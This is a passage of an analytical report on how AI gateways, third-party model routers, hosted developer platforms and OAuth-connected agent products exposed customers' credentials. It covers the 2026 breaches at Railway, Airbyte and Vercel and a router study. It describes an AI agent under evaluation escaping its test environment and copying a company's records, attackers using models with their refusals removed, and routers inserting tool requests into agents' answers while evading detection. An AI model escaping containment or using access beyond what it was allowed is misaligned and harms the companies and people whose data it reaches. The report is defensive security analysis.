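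| The gateway's master key | Running the gateway, including issuing new virtual keys | Caps set with the providers, and a gateway that strangers cannot connect to |
| A provider's key | Any model that the key may use, usually from any computer | A cap and restrictions set with the provider |
| Control of the gateway's server | The stored keys, plus whatever the server may do in the cloud account | Narrow cloud permissions as well as the caps |

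A virtual key's limits hold only if the gateway enforces them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* mentions a LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its provider keys. Someone whose virtual key had a $5 spending limit could therefore have obtained provider keys without that limit.

Microsoft recommends giving each team virtual keys with spending limits, and keeping provider keys in a separate store instead of in environment variables. A separate store would have reduced what the intruders gained from the first step of the LiteLLM intrusion, but it wouldn't fully protect the keys, because the gateway, like n8n, must still be able to read the ones it uses. Microsoft also advises giving the gateway's database account access only to what it needs. This would have helped less in the case Microsoft investigated, because the intruders copied records that the gateway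 does need.

Cloud permissions are a separate limit. In Darktrace's case, the server needed no stored key to use Bedrock because Amazon recognised the server itself. The owner therefore had no key to cancel, but could still have restricted the server to one or two cheap models. Narrow permissions may also be why the second account's requests to Bedrock failed, though Darktrace does not give the reason.

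A spending cap can stop the company's own agents. This happens when a thief uses up the budget, and it may also happen in a busy month if the cap is low enough to make theft unprofitable. For most companies an interruption is easier to bear than an unlimited bill, but a hospital or bank that depends on its agents might reasonably choose a higher cap and closer monitoring.

### Routers that strangers run

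Some developers send their agents' requests through someone else's gateway, usually called a router, instead of running their own. Routers give access to many models for free or at a low price. They often run the same software that developers use for their own gateways. One example is New API, a program derived from One API, whose container image has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

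A router can read every prompt, answer and tool result that passes through it, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent cannot tell whether an answer is the provider's or a substitute. A substitute can include a request to use a tool, which the agent may carry out.

Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify stores, and found 400 free ones in public online communities. They also deliberately exposed credentials that they could monitor.

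| What the router did | Number of routers |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into answers | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Altered answers only under certain conditions, to avoid detection | 2 |
| Used planted AWS credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted private key | 1 |

The researchers used bait credentials to test real routers that anyone could have used. About 2 per cent inserted code and 4 per cent used the AWS credentials. These rates may not hold for routers in general, because the researchers tested the routers they could find rather than a random sample. The true rates in their sample may also be higher, since a router that misbehaves only under certain conditions can easily pass a test.

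In the notation for reach, let $C(g)$ be the set of agents that send their model requests through router $g$. Whoever controls the router can put requests to use tools in front of all of them, so at worst

$$\bigcup_{a \in C(g)} R(a) \subseteq R(g)$$

The router's operator can act on the developer's machine without a password by using the permissions the agent already has. This gives the operator roughly the developer's own authority if the agent is a coding agent that can run commands, but very little if it can only search public web pages.

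Human approval would reduce this risk, but few people using the researchers' decoys required it. In 401 of 440 sessions with the coding agent Codex, the agent was already allowed to act without asking. The sessions also exposed 99 credentials to the researchers. The decoys and the leaked key were meant to show how an honest router can become dangerous. Its operator may pass requests on to a cheaper service, and the developer, who chose only the first router, never learns about that service.

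The same formula applies to a company's own gateway once an intruder controls it. In the break-ins that Microsoft and Darktrace investigated, the intruders wanted keys and processors, and neither company mentions any tampering with agents.

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that a developer can use without the router's help. The first blocks any tool request that a fixed policy does not allow. The second screens answers for anything unusual. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that this screening caught 89 per cent of plain insertions but only about half of those designed to avoid detection. The third is a log that nobody can alter, which helps an investigation but does not prevent an attack.

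Providers could offer a stronger remedy by signing their answers, so that an agent could reject any that had been changed on the way. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did this. Signatures also wouldn't prevent credential theft, because a router can copy a password from a message without changing it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in a sealed part of the processor that even its operator cannot read, and having the router prove to the agent which program it is running. This addresses both tampering and credential theft, but only if router operators agree to it, and those who profit from stolen credentials have no reason to.

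## Hosted platforms: customer credentials stolen from October to December 2026

A hosted platform holds credentials for thousands of companies, whereas a company that runs its own gateway mainly puts its own keys at risk. In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into a series of hosted platforms. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine disclosed intrusions in October. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports another twenty related disclosures by 23 November. All three authors work for Wiz, the security company that ran the LiteLLM decoys.

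Only some of the victims are strictly orchestration platforms. Trigger.dev and Pipedream coordinate workflows, which can include agents. Airbyte copies data between services, such as from a shop's database to its analytics system. Railway and Northflank are general hosts that build and run developers' applications, which may or may not be agents, and supply databases for them. But customers give each of these companies credentials so that their software can run unattended.

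### Why one intrusion reaches so many customers

An attacker who wants the keys from a thousand Langflow servers has to break into a thousand servers. On a hosted platform, customers share build machines, databases and the administrative access of the platform's staff. Let $S_k$ be the set of credentials that customer $k$ has stored, and let $P(s)$ be what credential $s$ permits. Through those credentials, customer $k$ can lose at most

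$$R_k = \bigcup_{s \in S_k} P(s)$$

If an attacker can read every customer's credentials, then

$$\bigcup_k R_k \subseteq R_{\text{platform}}$$

A customer can't do anything about the platform's mistakes, but it does choose what goes into its own $S_k$.

*Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 14 and 15 October an attacker used leaked credentials belonging to Zeabur, a small host, to read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrative tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. Staff had missed them when replacing credentials after a breach in August. Zeabur is closing down because of the incident.

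A platform can also expose customers without storing any of their passwords. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had created roles in their own Amazon cloud accounts that Qubole's account could use. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intruder who used Qubole's credentials between 14 and 26 October to enter several customers' accounts through those roles, then collected secrets and read stored data. How much the intruder could do in each account depended on the role the customer had set up, perhaps years before.

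### Railway: twenty-six hours in October

The Railway intrusion is the best documented of the series. Most of the times below come from the company's own account, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The decryption period comes from *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* ("$740,000 for other people's AI requests") (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Railway's findings.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
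|---|---|
| 20 October, 06:50 | The attacker began probing the machines that build customers' applications |
| 07:28 | The attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read files outside the build, including a credential |
| 13:58 | An alert about unusual requests reached the engineer on call |
| 17:03 | Railway stopped all builds |
| 17:28 | Railway replaced the stolen credential |
| 21 October, 04:42 to 07:14 | The attacker requested decryption of customers' variables |
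| 07:22 | Railway stopped all builds again |
| 09:24 | Railway removed the attacker from its systems |
| 20:19 | Railway cancelled every user's session and tokens |
| 22 October, 22:49 | Builds were available again on all plans |

Railway ran several customers' builds on one virtual machine and relied on software to keep them apart. The flaw let the attacker read some of the machine's own files. One contained a credential that build servers used to authenticate to a few internal systems for jobs such as storing a finished build.

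The credential should have worked only for build jobs, but the program that scheduled the builds accepted it as proof of a trusted client without checking its purpose. According to Antipov, the attacker could then read the records of 353 builds, including variables saved in them. One of these builds was for Railway's own support site, and the attacker used it to obtain a copy of the repository that contains the code for many of Railway's services.

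By that evening, Railway's engineers had fixed the flaw, replaced the credential and restricted what build servers could connect to. They believed they had contained the intrusion, so they let customers build again. But the attacker now had a detailed description of Railway's internal systems and used it to find a mistake in the rules for granting temporary cloud access. The attacker used that mistake to get back into Railway's infrastructure, then obtained a key to a management server that held what was needed to decrypt customers' variables.

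Cooper and colleagues estimate that at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. A workspace is where a customer keeps its projects. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) describes this figure as an upper limit, because Railway could not tell which values the attacker had recovered. Railway confirmed the theft of linked access tokens belonging to 1,852 users, including tokens for GitHub. It has revoked the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts or that the attacker had downloaded customers' source code.

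Railway first notified the public at 20:44 on 21 October, more than thirteen hours after the last decryption request. That notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), advised every user to replace every stored secret and said Railway had asked the AI providers to cancel keys without waiting for their owners. The request was probably more useful than the advice, since some customers would not read the notice for days. Railway had also paused deployments, so a customer who cancelled an old key immediately may have had no way to give a running application the new one.

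Railway has since moved builds to separate, temporary virtual machines. An attacker who escapes from a build should find no other customer's build on the same machine. The change wouldn't have corrected the scheduler's mistake or the cloud access rules.

### Why encryption did not protect the variables

Railway encrypted its customers' variables in the database, but this has the same limit as n8n's encryption at rest. The platform has to decrypt a model key whenever an application starts, often with no customer present, so an intruder with the platform's permissions can decrypt it too.

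Railway used a separate key management service, which holds encryption keys and decrypts data on request. Such a service can check that a request carries valid credentials, but it can't easily distinguish the platform starting an application from an intruder using the platform's credentials. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attacker reached both the encrypted database and the information needed to decrypt it.

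The encryption probably still reduced the damage, because a copy of an unencrypted database would have exposed everything in it at once. The attacker had to request decryption, prioritized AI providers' secrets, and had about two and a half hours before the requests stopped. Railway used records of those requests to work out its upper limit. Capping how many variables the service decrypts per hour might have helped further, though a host would need a way around the cap when it has to restart thousands of applications after a fault.

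### What the stolen credentials were worth

Thieves ran up about $740,000 in charges on AI models with keys taken from Railway. Railway believes the attacker meant to sell the keys to resellers of model access, whose customers would use them for distillation (training one model on another's answers). Railway is asking providers for refunds and has promised to pay any charges they refuse to refund. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the gateway OpenRouter declined to give refunds.

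The charges average $7.40 across 100,000 workspaces, but any one customer's loss could be far from that figure. Many workspaces may have lost nothing, while users of OpenCode, a coding agent whose maker was another October victim, reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars.

Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys that they could trace to one of the breached platforms, which they do not name. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For days afterwards, the keys were used for only a few calls at regular intervals, apparently to check that they still worked. Heavy use of the first key began four days after the test and reached about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. If the owner had replaced the key during those four days, the theft would have cost almost nothing.

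That key also had permission to use models through Amazon's data centres worldwide. The thief spread the calls across regions, and Amazon slowed only about 6 per cent of them. Limiting the key to one region would probably have slowed the theft, with little inconvenience to an owner whose own software ran in one place. Together the two keys produced about 2.5 million calls and $100,000 in charges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

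Customers had stored other kinds of secrets on Railway. *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets* (Stone, 2026) reports the researcher Taylor Monahan's estimate that thieves took about $371,000 in cryptocurrency from more than 200 addresses. Monahan links the thefts to Railway, but Railway had not confirmed that the wallets belonged to its customers.

The same breach could therefore cost two customers very different amounts:

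| What the customer had stored | What a thief could do with it | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A model key with a $50 monthly cap | Use up to $50 of models a month | The provider's cap |
| A model key without a cap | Run models until someone cancels the key | How soon that happens |
| A key to a cryptocurrency exchange that allows trading but not withdrawals | Make bad trades, but not send coins away | The key's scope, and a restriction to the customer's own server |
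| A wallet's private key | Take everything in the wallet | Only the amount kept there |
| A database password | Read or change whatever that database account may | The account's permissions, and whether the database accepts outside connections |

The private key is the worst of these because nobody can cancel it, so, as Stone points out, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet. The attacker also requested database and payment secrets from Railway's systems, but Railway found no evidence that anyone had used them to enter customers' databases.

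### Northflank, Trigger.dev and Pipedream

Northflank learned of the intrusion on 30 October from an alert Wiz sent at 11:43 UTC. TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach* gives the company's timeline. Engineers looked at the alert within a minute and changed the network rules at 12:02. At 13:40 Northflank told customers to replace their environment variables, and 18 minutes later it told them to "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted."

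Northflank warned customers much faster than Railway did, although it knew less at the time. Early warnings like this create a day of unnecessary work for some customers, but anyone holding an uncapped model key needs the extra hours. By 15:12, several users had already confirmed that someone was using their AI keys.

Bot Mutiny reported on 1 November that Northflank had not said how the attacker got in, how many customers were affected or whether the attacker had stolen other kinds of credentials. Seven parts of the platform still showed major outages that day. The instruction covering "all environment variables" was precautionary, so it shouldn't be used to count stolen secrets.

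Trigger.dev disclosed its intrusion on 1 November. Allam (2026) writes in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of "a subset of organizations". The company blocked the method of attack and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The notice does not state how many organisations were affected or what caused the intrusion.

Pipedream took its platform offline on 4 December. This stops an intruder from collecting more credentials, but it also stops customers' workflows and does not disable keys already copied. Railway needed almost three weeks to publish a full account and Airbyte needed two, so a reliable list of what the intruder took from Pipedream may not appear before late December.

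### Airbyte and credentials that expire

Customers give Airbyte credentials for the databases and services it copies data between. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, names two weaknesses that let an attacker in on 16 November. One of Airbyte's MCP servers had inadequate security controls, and the Connector Builder, which customers use to build connections to new services, could reach Airbyte's internal network.

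By 11:00 Pacific time, the attacker had entered Airbyte's software build system and obtained its secrets. The attacker first accessed customers' credentials at 18:20. Staff declared a security incident at 22:36 and had shut down the whole service by 04:45 the next morning. Airbyte confirmed or could not rule out that the attacker had read the credentials of about 20 per cent of Airbyte Cloud's customers. Neither Airbyte nor the forensic firm it hired found evidence that the attacker had taken the data that Airbyte was copying. But a stolen database password could still give direct access to the database, so customers also had to check their own logs.

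Airbyte Flex customers were unaffected. Flex handles data on the customer's own servers, isolated from Airbyte Cloud. This is the most direct way to avoid being affected by a breach of a shared platform, but the customer has to run and protect those servers, which is much of the work that people pay a hosted platform to do.

Airbyte restored most of its service on 19 and 20 November. On 25 November the attacker published altered copies of Airbyte's platform and nine of its connectors on Docker Hub, a public site for container images. For a few hours, these copies could send credentials to an outside server from both Airbyte Cloud and users' own servers running the open-source version. Tricot treats the altered images as part of the same incident and lists the ability to publish on Docker Hub among the things the attacker obtained, so a publishing credential probably still worked after the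 first clean-up.

Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones of narrow scope. The two changes limit different things. Narrow scope makes $P(s)$ smaller, so that a thief can do less with a credential. A short life reduces the time in which the thief can do it. If a credential expires by itself after $\tau$ days, the earlier limit on the loss from a stolen key, with daily spending $r$, the owner's delay $t$ and the provider's cap $c_{\max}$, becomes

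$$\text{loss} \le \min\bigl(r \min(t, \tau),\; c_{\max}\bigr)$$

If a stolen credential expires after an hour, the loss depends little on how quickly the owner reacts. With that limit, the two keys that Wiz followed would have expired days before the first bulk use, and a publishing credential copied on 16 November would have been useless on 25 November.

An expiry date is much less effective against an intruder who is still inside the platform, because the intruder may be able to request a new credential when the old one expires. Railway's second break-in depended on temporary cloud access, which the attacker obtained because the rules about who could have it were wrong. Short-lived credentials also aren't always available. Many databases and AI services still issue passwords and keys that last until someone cancels them, and Airbyte can't change how its customers' other suppliers work.

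### Whether the attackers were AI agents

Several of the companies believe AI agents attacked them. According to Read and McCarthy, Fireworks AI, OpenCode and the developer tool company Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm". Cooper and colleagues describe the Railway intrusion as "a contest of agent speed". They write that the attacker used models with their built-in refusals removed, along with a program that Wiz compared to ARTEX, the open-source security tester that Amazon's decoys had also recorded. Tricot says Airbyte found evidence of an open-source attack framework, most likely ARTEX.

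The strongest published evidence comes from a related campaign that McCarthy and Ramati tie, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations. The attacker's software labelled its work in the victims' records, using names that included "pentest" and a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next. A person trying to stay hidden has no obvious reason to do this. The software also sent requests to a single target from more than 220 internet addresses, and tried stolen keys, sign-up pages and open storage in parallel, but these features prove little because an ordinary script can do the same. Wiz also had one operator's leaked logs, so it could compare the attacker's side of an attack with the victim's.

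The evidence that an AI agent was involved is thinner for the individual platforms. Railway's attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw 38 minutes after the first recorded probe. An agent might work that fast, but so might a person who had already studied the platform as an ordinary customer. Testing many stolen keys within a minute requires automation but not an AI model. A company that has lost its customers' keys also has a reason to describe its attacker as unusually capable, and Wiz sells products for detecting such attacks. Northflank said only that the misuse of keys "may be consistent" with the wider pattern, and Trigger.dev did not discuss in its notice who or what the attacker was.

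Agents were very likely involved at Airbyte and probably at Railway, but it's unclear whether they were involved at Northflank, Trigger.dev and Pipedream. Traces of ARTEX don't show that one group was responsible. McCarthy and Ramati warn that the program has hundreds of modified copies and many unrelated users. Read and McCarthy also found no single flaw or supplier behind the October cases.

Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI all traced their break-ins to stolen or leaked credentials, and Airbyte traced its own to two exposed parts of its service, so agents don't explain why the break-ins were possible either. Agents do shorten the time available for a response. Railway replaced the first stolen credential ten hours after the theft, and by then the attacker had what was needed to find another way in.

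### WorkOS: an agent that left its test

WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to other companies, discovered on 30 October that someone had copied records in bulk from one of its internal tools. A security researcher later came forward about the incident, which had looked like another case in the series. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the researcher had been using ARTEX to measure how well AI performs at cybersecurity tasks, and the agent had escaped from its isolated test environment. An independent forensic firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs.

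WorkOS identifies four missing protections. The tool was open to the internet, though only staff should have been able to connect to it. It accepted a predictable credential intended for developers' own machines. It did not limit how fast a caller could request records. Monitoring did not detect the agent's first entry on 25 October, so the company found out five days later, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The bulk copying had ended by then.

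The agent obtained business contacts, account histories, information about how customers used WorkOS's products, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. The tool combined data from sales and support systems, and the investigation found no effect on anything else. The agent had already left its test environment, but its access was still limited to what one badly protected tool could read. The researcher told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and not shared, though a log can't show that no copy remains.

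This case was more like the escape of OpenAI's test models in July than the theft of keys from Railway, even though the software was the same kind. An investigator who finds traces of ARTEX can tell which program was running, but not who started it or whether they meant it to be there. Another case that month did not involve criminals either. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports that an engineer at Railway admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a competing host. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, but that no data was lost.

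## Context.ai and Vercel: the cost of one broad grant of access

Six months before the breaches at Railway and Northflank, an attacker read customers' environment variables at Vercel, another company that hosts developers' applications. The attacker got in through AI Office Suite, an agent product from a small company, Context.ai. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and given the product broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, a business suite for mail, calendars and documents.

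### From a game cheat to customers' keys

Context.ai released AI Office Suite in June 2025, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. That required users' access tokens, which Context.ai held.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the attack to February 2026. A Context.ai employee looking for cheats for the game Roblox infected a computer with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved logins. Lumma Stealer took the employee's logins for Google Workspace and for several services that Context.ai used to run its product. Hudson Rock, which sells access to records of such infections, calls it "highly probable" that the attack began with this one, because it knows of no other infection at Context.ai. This inference is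 reasonable, but Context.ai did not mention malware in its statement.

In March an intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down both the environment and the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' tokens before the shutdown.

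According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' variables. Vercel has not explained how each step led to the next, and it declined to answer CyberScoop's questions for *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

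Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. It described the affected customers as a "limited subset", later reported "a small number" of additional accounts, and never published a total. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said were Vercel's access keys, source code and databases for $2 million. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel and several partners checked the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers and found no tampering.

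### Where the published timelines disagree

Sources disagree most about when the attack began. The first version of *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a report by the security company Trend Micro, put the start in June 2024, which would mean nobody noticed the attacker for 22 months. On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026 and said it had also overstated how many customers' secrets were at risk. A day later, IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) still gave 2024. February 2026 is much more plausible, because AI Office Suite did not exist in 2024.

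It is also unclear when the attacker first used the Vercel employee's token. Trend Micro says March and cites both companies, but neither company's statement gives a date. *The default Google Cloud Platform settings*, an analysis of the breach, says the attacker had access to Vercel's Workspace for two months. That period probably starts with the malware infection, since the attacker does not seem to have had the token until March.

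A third question is when the stolen secrets began to circulate. Andrey Zagoruiko, a Vercel customer, reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked model key. Zagoruiko said the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach by then. If the report is accurate, someone had at least one customer's key more than a week before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

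### How a token gets its scope

AI Office Suite used OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an application access to an account without handing over a password. The application asks for particular permissions, called scopes, on a consent screen. If the user agrees, Google issues tokens that work only for that application and those scopes. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that the application stores the tokens on its own servers so it can contact Google later. A thief who breaks into those servers can therefore steal the tokens, but not the user's password.

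The scopes can be narrow or wide. Google's list for Drive, its file storage service, includes these three:

| Scope | What the application may do | What a thief with the token gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Read and change every file the user can open | Can copy, alter or delete those files |
| Read-only | Read the same files | Can copy them, including any that contain passwords |
| Read-only, file details | See names and other details, but not contents | Learns which files exist |

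A token can't give an application more access than the user has. The limit has the same form as for ServiceNow's agents, except that $\sigma$, the set of actions that the token's scopes allow, replaces the agent's tools. The token gives its holder

$$P(u) \cap \sigma$$

The Vercel employee chose "Allow All", which granted every permission that AI Office Suite requested. This made $\sigma$ so wide that the token was limited mainly by what the employee could open in Workspace.

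That limit was probably weak. Push Security (2026), which sells tools for controlling such connections, notes that a user's access includes shared drives, shared calendars and documents colleagues have shared. A developer who can open internal instructions and stored secrets passes on access to all of them with one click.

Accounts differ on what the employee allowed. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes broad read access, while *The default Google Cloud Platform settings* describes read and write access to mail, files and calendars. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai has published the list of scopes. The difference may not have mattered much, because read access is enough to find a password in a shared document. The formula covers only what the token itself allows, so it leaves out any other system that such a password opens. The attacker may have used one to get from Workspace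 into Vercel's own systems, though that is a guess.

### Which narrower permission would have helped

A narrower scope would have reduced what the attacker could see in Workspace. An application that builds presentations might need only the few documents a user chooses, and an attacker who stole a token limited to those documents could not have searched the employee's mail. But an agent meant to act across all of a user's applications is useful partly because its scopes are wide, so an employee who wants it to work has a reason to accept them.

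A stricter policy on outside applications at Vercel could have stopped the attack earlier. Google lets a company's administrators block an application, trust it fully or limit it to particular data. If Vercel had required approval for new applications, the employee would have had to request AI Office Suite, and an administrator could have refused or limited its access. Forrester adds that Vercel's checks on suppliers would not have covered the product, since many companies review only suppliers they pay.

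Nudge Security, whose business is tracking the applications that employees connect, calls blocking "a losing strategy" because employees get around the rules. But its technology chief, Jaime Blasco, recommends administrator approval (Pages, 2026, in *AI Autopsy*). In this case, a workaround would have been less dangerous than connecting a work account. An employee who gave up waiting for approval and used a personal Google account might have uploaded a few company documents to Context.ai, but could not have given it access to the work mailbox.

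The lifetime of the tokens also mattered. Google issues an access token, which expires, and a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens. Refresh tokens can last for months and, as Trend Micro notes, keep working after the user changes their password. A short-lived access token therefore does little to limit a thief who has both, unless the refresh token also expires or someone revokes it. Context.ai closed AI Office Suite in March, when its users' tokens no longer had any purpose, but according to Push Security neither Context.ai nor Vercel revoked the access. Revoking every token that month might have prevented the breach at Vercel, if the attacker had not yet used the employee's.

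Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", after which Vercel would never display its value again, but this setting was off by default. VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any variable marked this way.

Trend Micro writes that Vercel did not encrypt stored variables unless they were marked sensitive. This seems to be a mistake, because Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all of them, and Vercel says the attacker decrypted the ones that were taken. The sensitive setting changed who could request decryption. Vercel decrypted ordinary variables for anyone with the right access, so an intruder with an employee's access could read them too. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* says the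 company decrypted sensitive variables only while building the customer's application.

Perkins, a software developer, credits the setting with saving customers in this incident but warns against relying on it, because the platform under attack still holds the protected values. The Railway breach in October supports that warning, since the attacker reached the system that decrypts variables for running applications.

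### Drift: hundreds of grants and one thief

Thieves had already stolen tokens from another AI product, Drift, in August 2025. Drift is a chat agent for sales teams from the software company Salesloft. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to enter Drift users' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep customer records, and exported large amounts of data. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), they then searched the data for passwords, tokens and access keys, which led Google to conclude that they were mainly after credentials.

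The damage also depended on what else each company had connected to Drift. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* (2025) reports that on 9 August the thieves entered a few Google Workspace mailboxes, all belonging to users who had linked Drift to their email.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Push Security gives a total of more than 1,000, but that includes victims of a separate breach at Gainsight.

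If a supplier $v$ holds a set of tokens $T_v$, and each token $t$ belongs to a user $u_t$ and has scopes $\sigma_t$, then a thief who copies them all gains

$$\bigcup_{t \in T_v} \bigl(P(u_t) \cap \sigma_t\bigr)$$

In the Drift theft, hundreds of the stolen tokens were useful, and each mostly led to one company's own records. Context.ai's tokens may also have belonged to hundreds of users, according to Vercel, but the only publicly known damage came through one token. It belonged to an employee of Vercel, which stored other companies' secrets.

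The two groups of victims therefore had different ways to protect themselves. A company that used Drift had granted the access itself, so it could, for example, have chosen not to link its mailboxes or kept passwords out of its Salesforce records. Vercel's customers had granted Context.ai nothing and had no reason to know it existed. They could only mark their variables as sensitive and limit what each stored credential could do.

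### What Vercel changed

Vercel quickly changed the default. Trend Micro wrote on 21 April that customers still had to mark each variable as sensitive. But release notes for Vercel's command-line program from about the same time, copied in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*, show that the program had begun to mark new variables as sensitive by default. The change applied to live applications and previews of new versions, but not to variables for developers' own machines, which could not yet be sensitive.

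Vercel has since replaced the setting with a choice between two types of variable, Config and Secret. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, team members with access can read a Config value after it is saved, but nobody can read a Secret value again. Secrets can now also be used in development. To turn a Secret into a Config, a customer has to delete it and create a new variable, so an intruder can't reveal a stored value by changing its type.

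The same update weakened one protection. Vercel is retiring a policy that let a team's owners require every variable for live applications and previews to be sensitive, because the policy also hid harmless settings that people needed to read. The replacement only requires a secret's live value to differ from its test values. That limits the damage from a leaked test key but doesn't stop a hurried developer from saving a model key as Config.

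*Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values* (Healey, 2026) reports that Vercel began removing long sensitive values from the logs of customers' builds in July. In August, Vercel released Vercel Connect for general use. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) explains that an agent using Connect requests a short-lived token for a service such as GitHub when it needs one, instead of storing a permanent token. One step of a task might get permission to read a single repository, and the next only permission to report a problem there. Zandi and colleagues acknowledge that the scope can be only as narrow as the other service allows.

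Connect leaves fewer lasting credentials for a thief to copy from a customer's variables, though an intruder still inside the running application could presumably request new ones. It would not have prevented the original grant to Context.ai, which Vercel's rules for its own Workspace allowed. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October without saying in its bulletin whether it had changed those rules.

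### Who was at fault

Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai. Context.ai puts some of the blame on Vercel, saying its settings "appear to have allowed" one employee to grant such broad access to a company account.

*The default Google Cloud Platform settings* puts most of the blame on default settings. It says they let employees connect outside applications without review, the resulting tokens last a long time, and Google may not challenge a login from a new country or device. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests*, however, says that Google blocks unfamiliar applications by default, though this may apply only to companies that have turned on the approval process. Blasco says that most companies' Google and Microsoft accounts still let any employee approve an application, and Vercel's evidently did.

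There is a strong case for blaming the settings, not the employee. Okta's *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace* says of fraudulent applications that "You can’t blame the user", and AI Office Suite was a genuine product. The employee could not have known that someone at Context.ai would later download a game cheat. But Vercel's administrators could have changed the default. Vercel had also left its own customers with an unsafe default. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* criticises it for expecting them, including people with no technical training, to mark each secret by hand.

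SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) accepts that a narrower grant would have reduced the damage but calls the focus on permissions "necessary but not sufficient". It argues that a company can't narrow a grant it doesn't know about, and that nobody at Vercel had worked out what an attacker could reach through Context.ai. SpecterOps sells software for mapping these attack paths, but the point holds without it. A company that requires approval for every new application already has part of the map, because it has a list of what its employees have connected.

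## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: the cloud role behind an agent

The Vercel employee saw a consent screen before granting AI Office Suite its access. But an agent that runs in a company's own cloud account usually gets its permissions from a role, which a program can take on without a password of its own. A setup tool may create that role without anyone reviewing it. In 2026, researchers showed on test systems that default roles on Amazon's and Google's agent platforms could let an attacker who compromised one agent reach much of what the company kept in the same account.

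### How a role becomes working credentials

Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's platform for building and running agents on AWS. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes how an agent there gets its access:

1. The owner creates the agent and attaches a role.
2. AWS starts the agent in a small virtual machine.
3. AgentCore takes on the role and delivers temporary credentials to that machine.
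4. The agent's code picks up the credentials and uses them to call other AWS services, for example to run a model or read a file.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* states that all code running on the machine assumes the role's identity. If an intruder gets code to run beside the agent, it can use the role's credentials, and AWS will generally treat its requests as the agent's own. The credentials expire, but that probably does little against an intruder who stays in the machine.

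AgentCore uses the same arrangement for four kinds of environment. Two run agents and always need a role. The other two are a code interpreter, where an agent runs code, and a browser that an agent can control. A role is optional for these two, and without one the machine has no AWS credentials to steal.

### Why the agent's instructions don't limit the damage

Suppose an owner tells an agent to discuss only invoices, and adds a filter that blocks other subjects. If $G(a)$ is the set of actions that the instructions and filters of agent $a$ allow, then an agent that behaves as intended can do

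$$P(a) \cap G(a)$$

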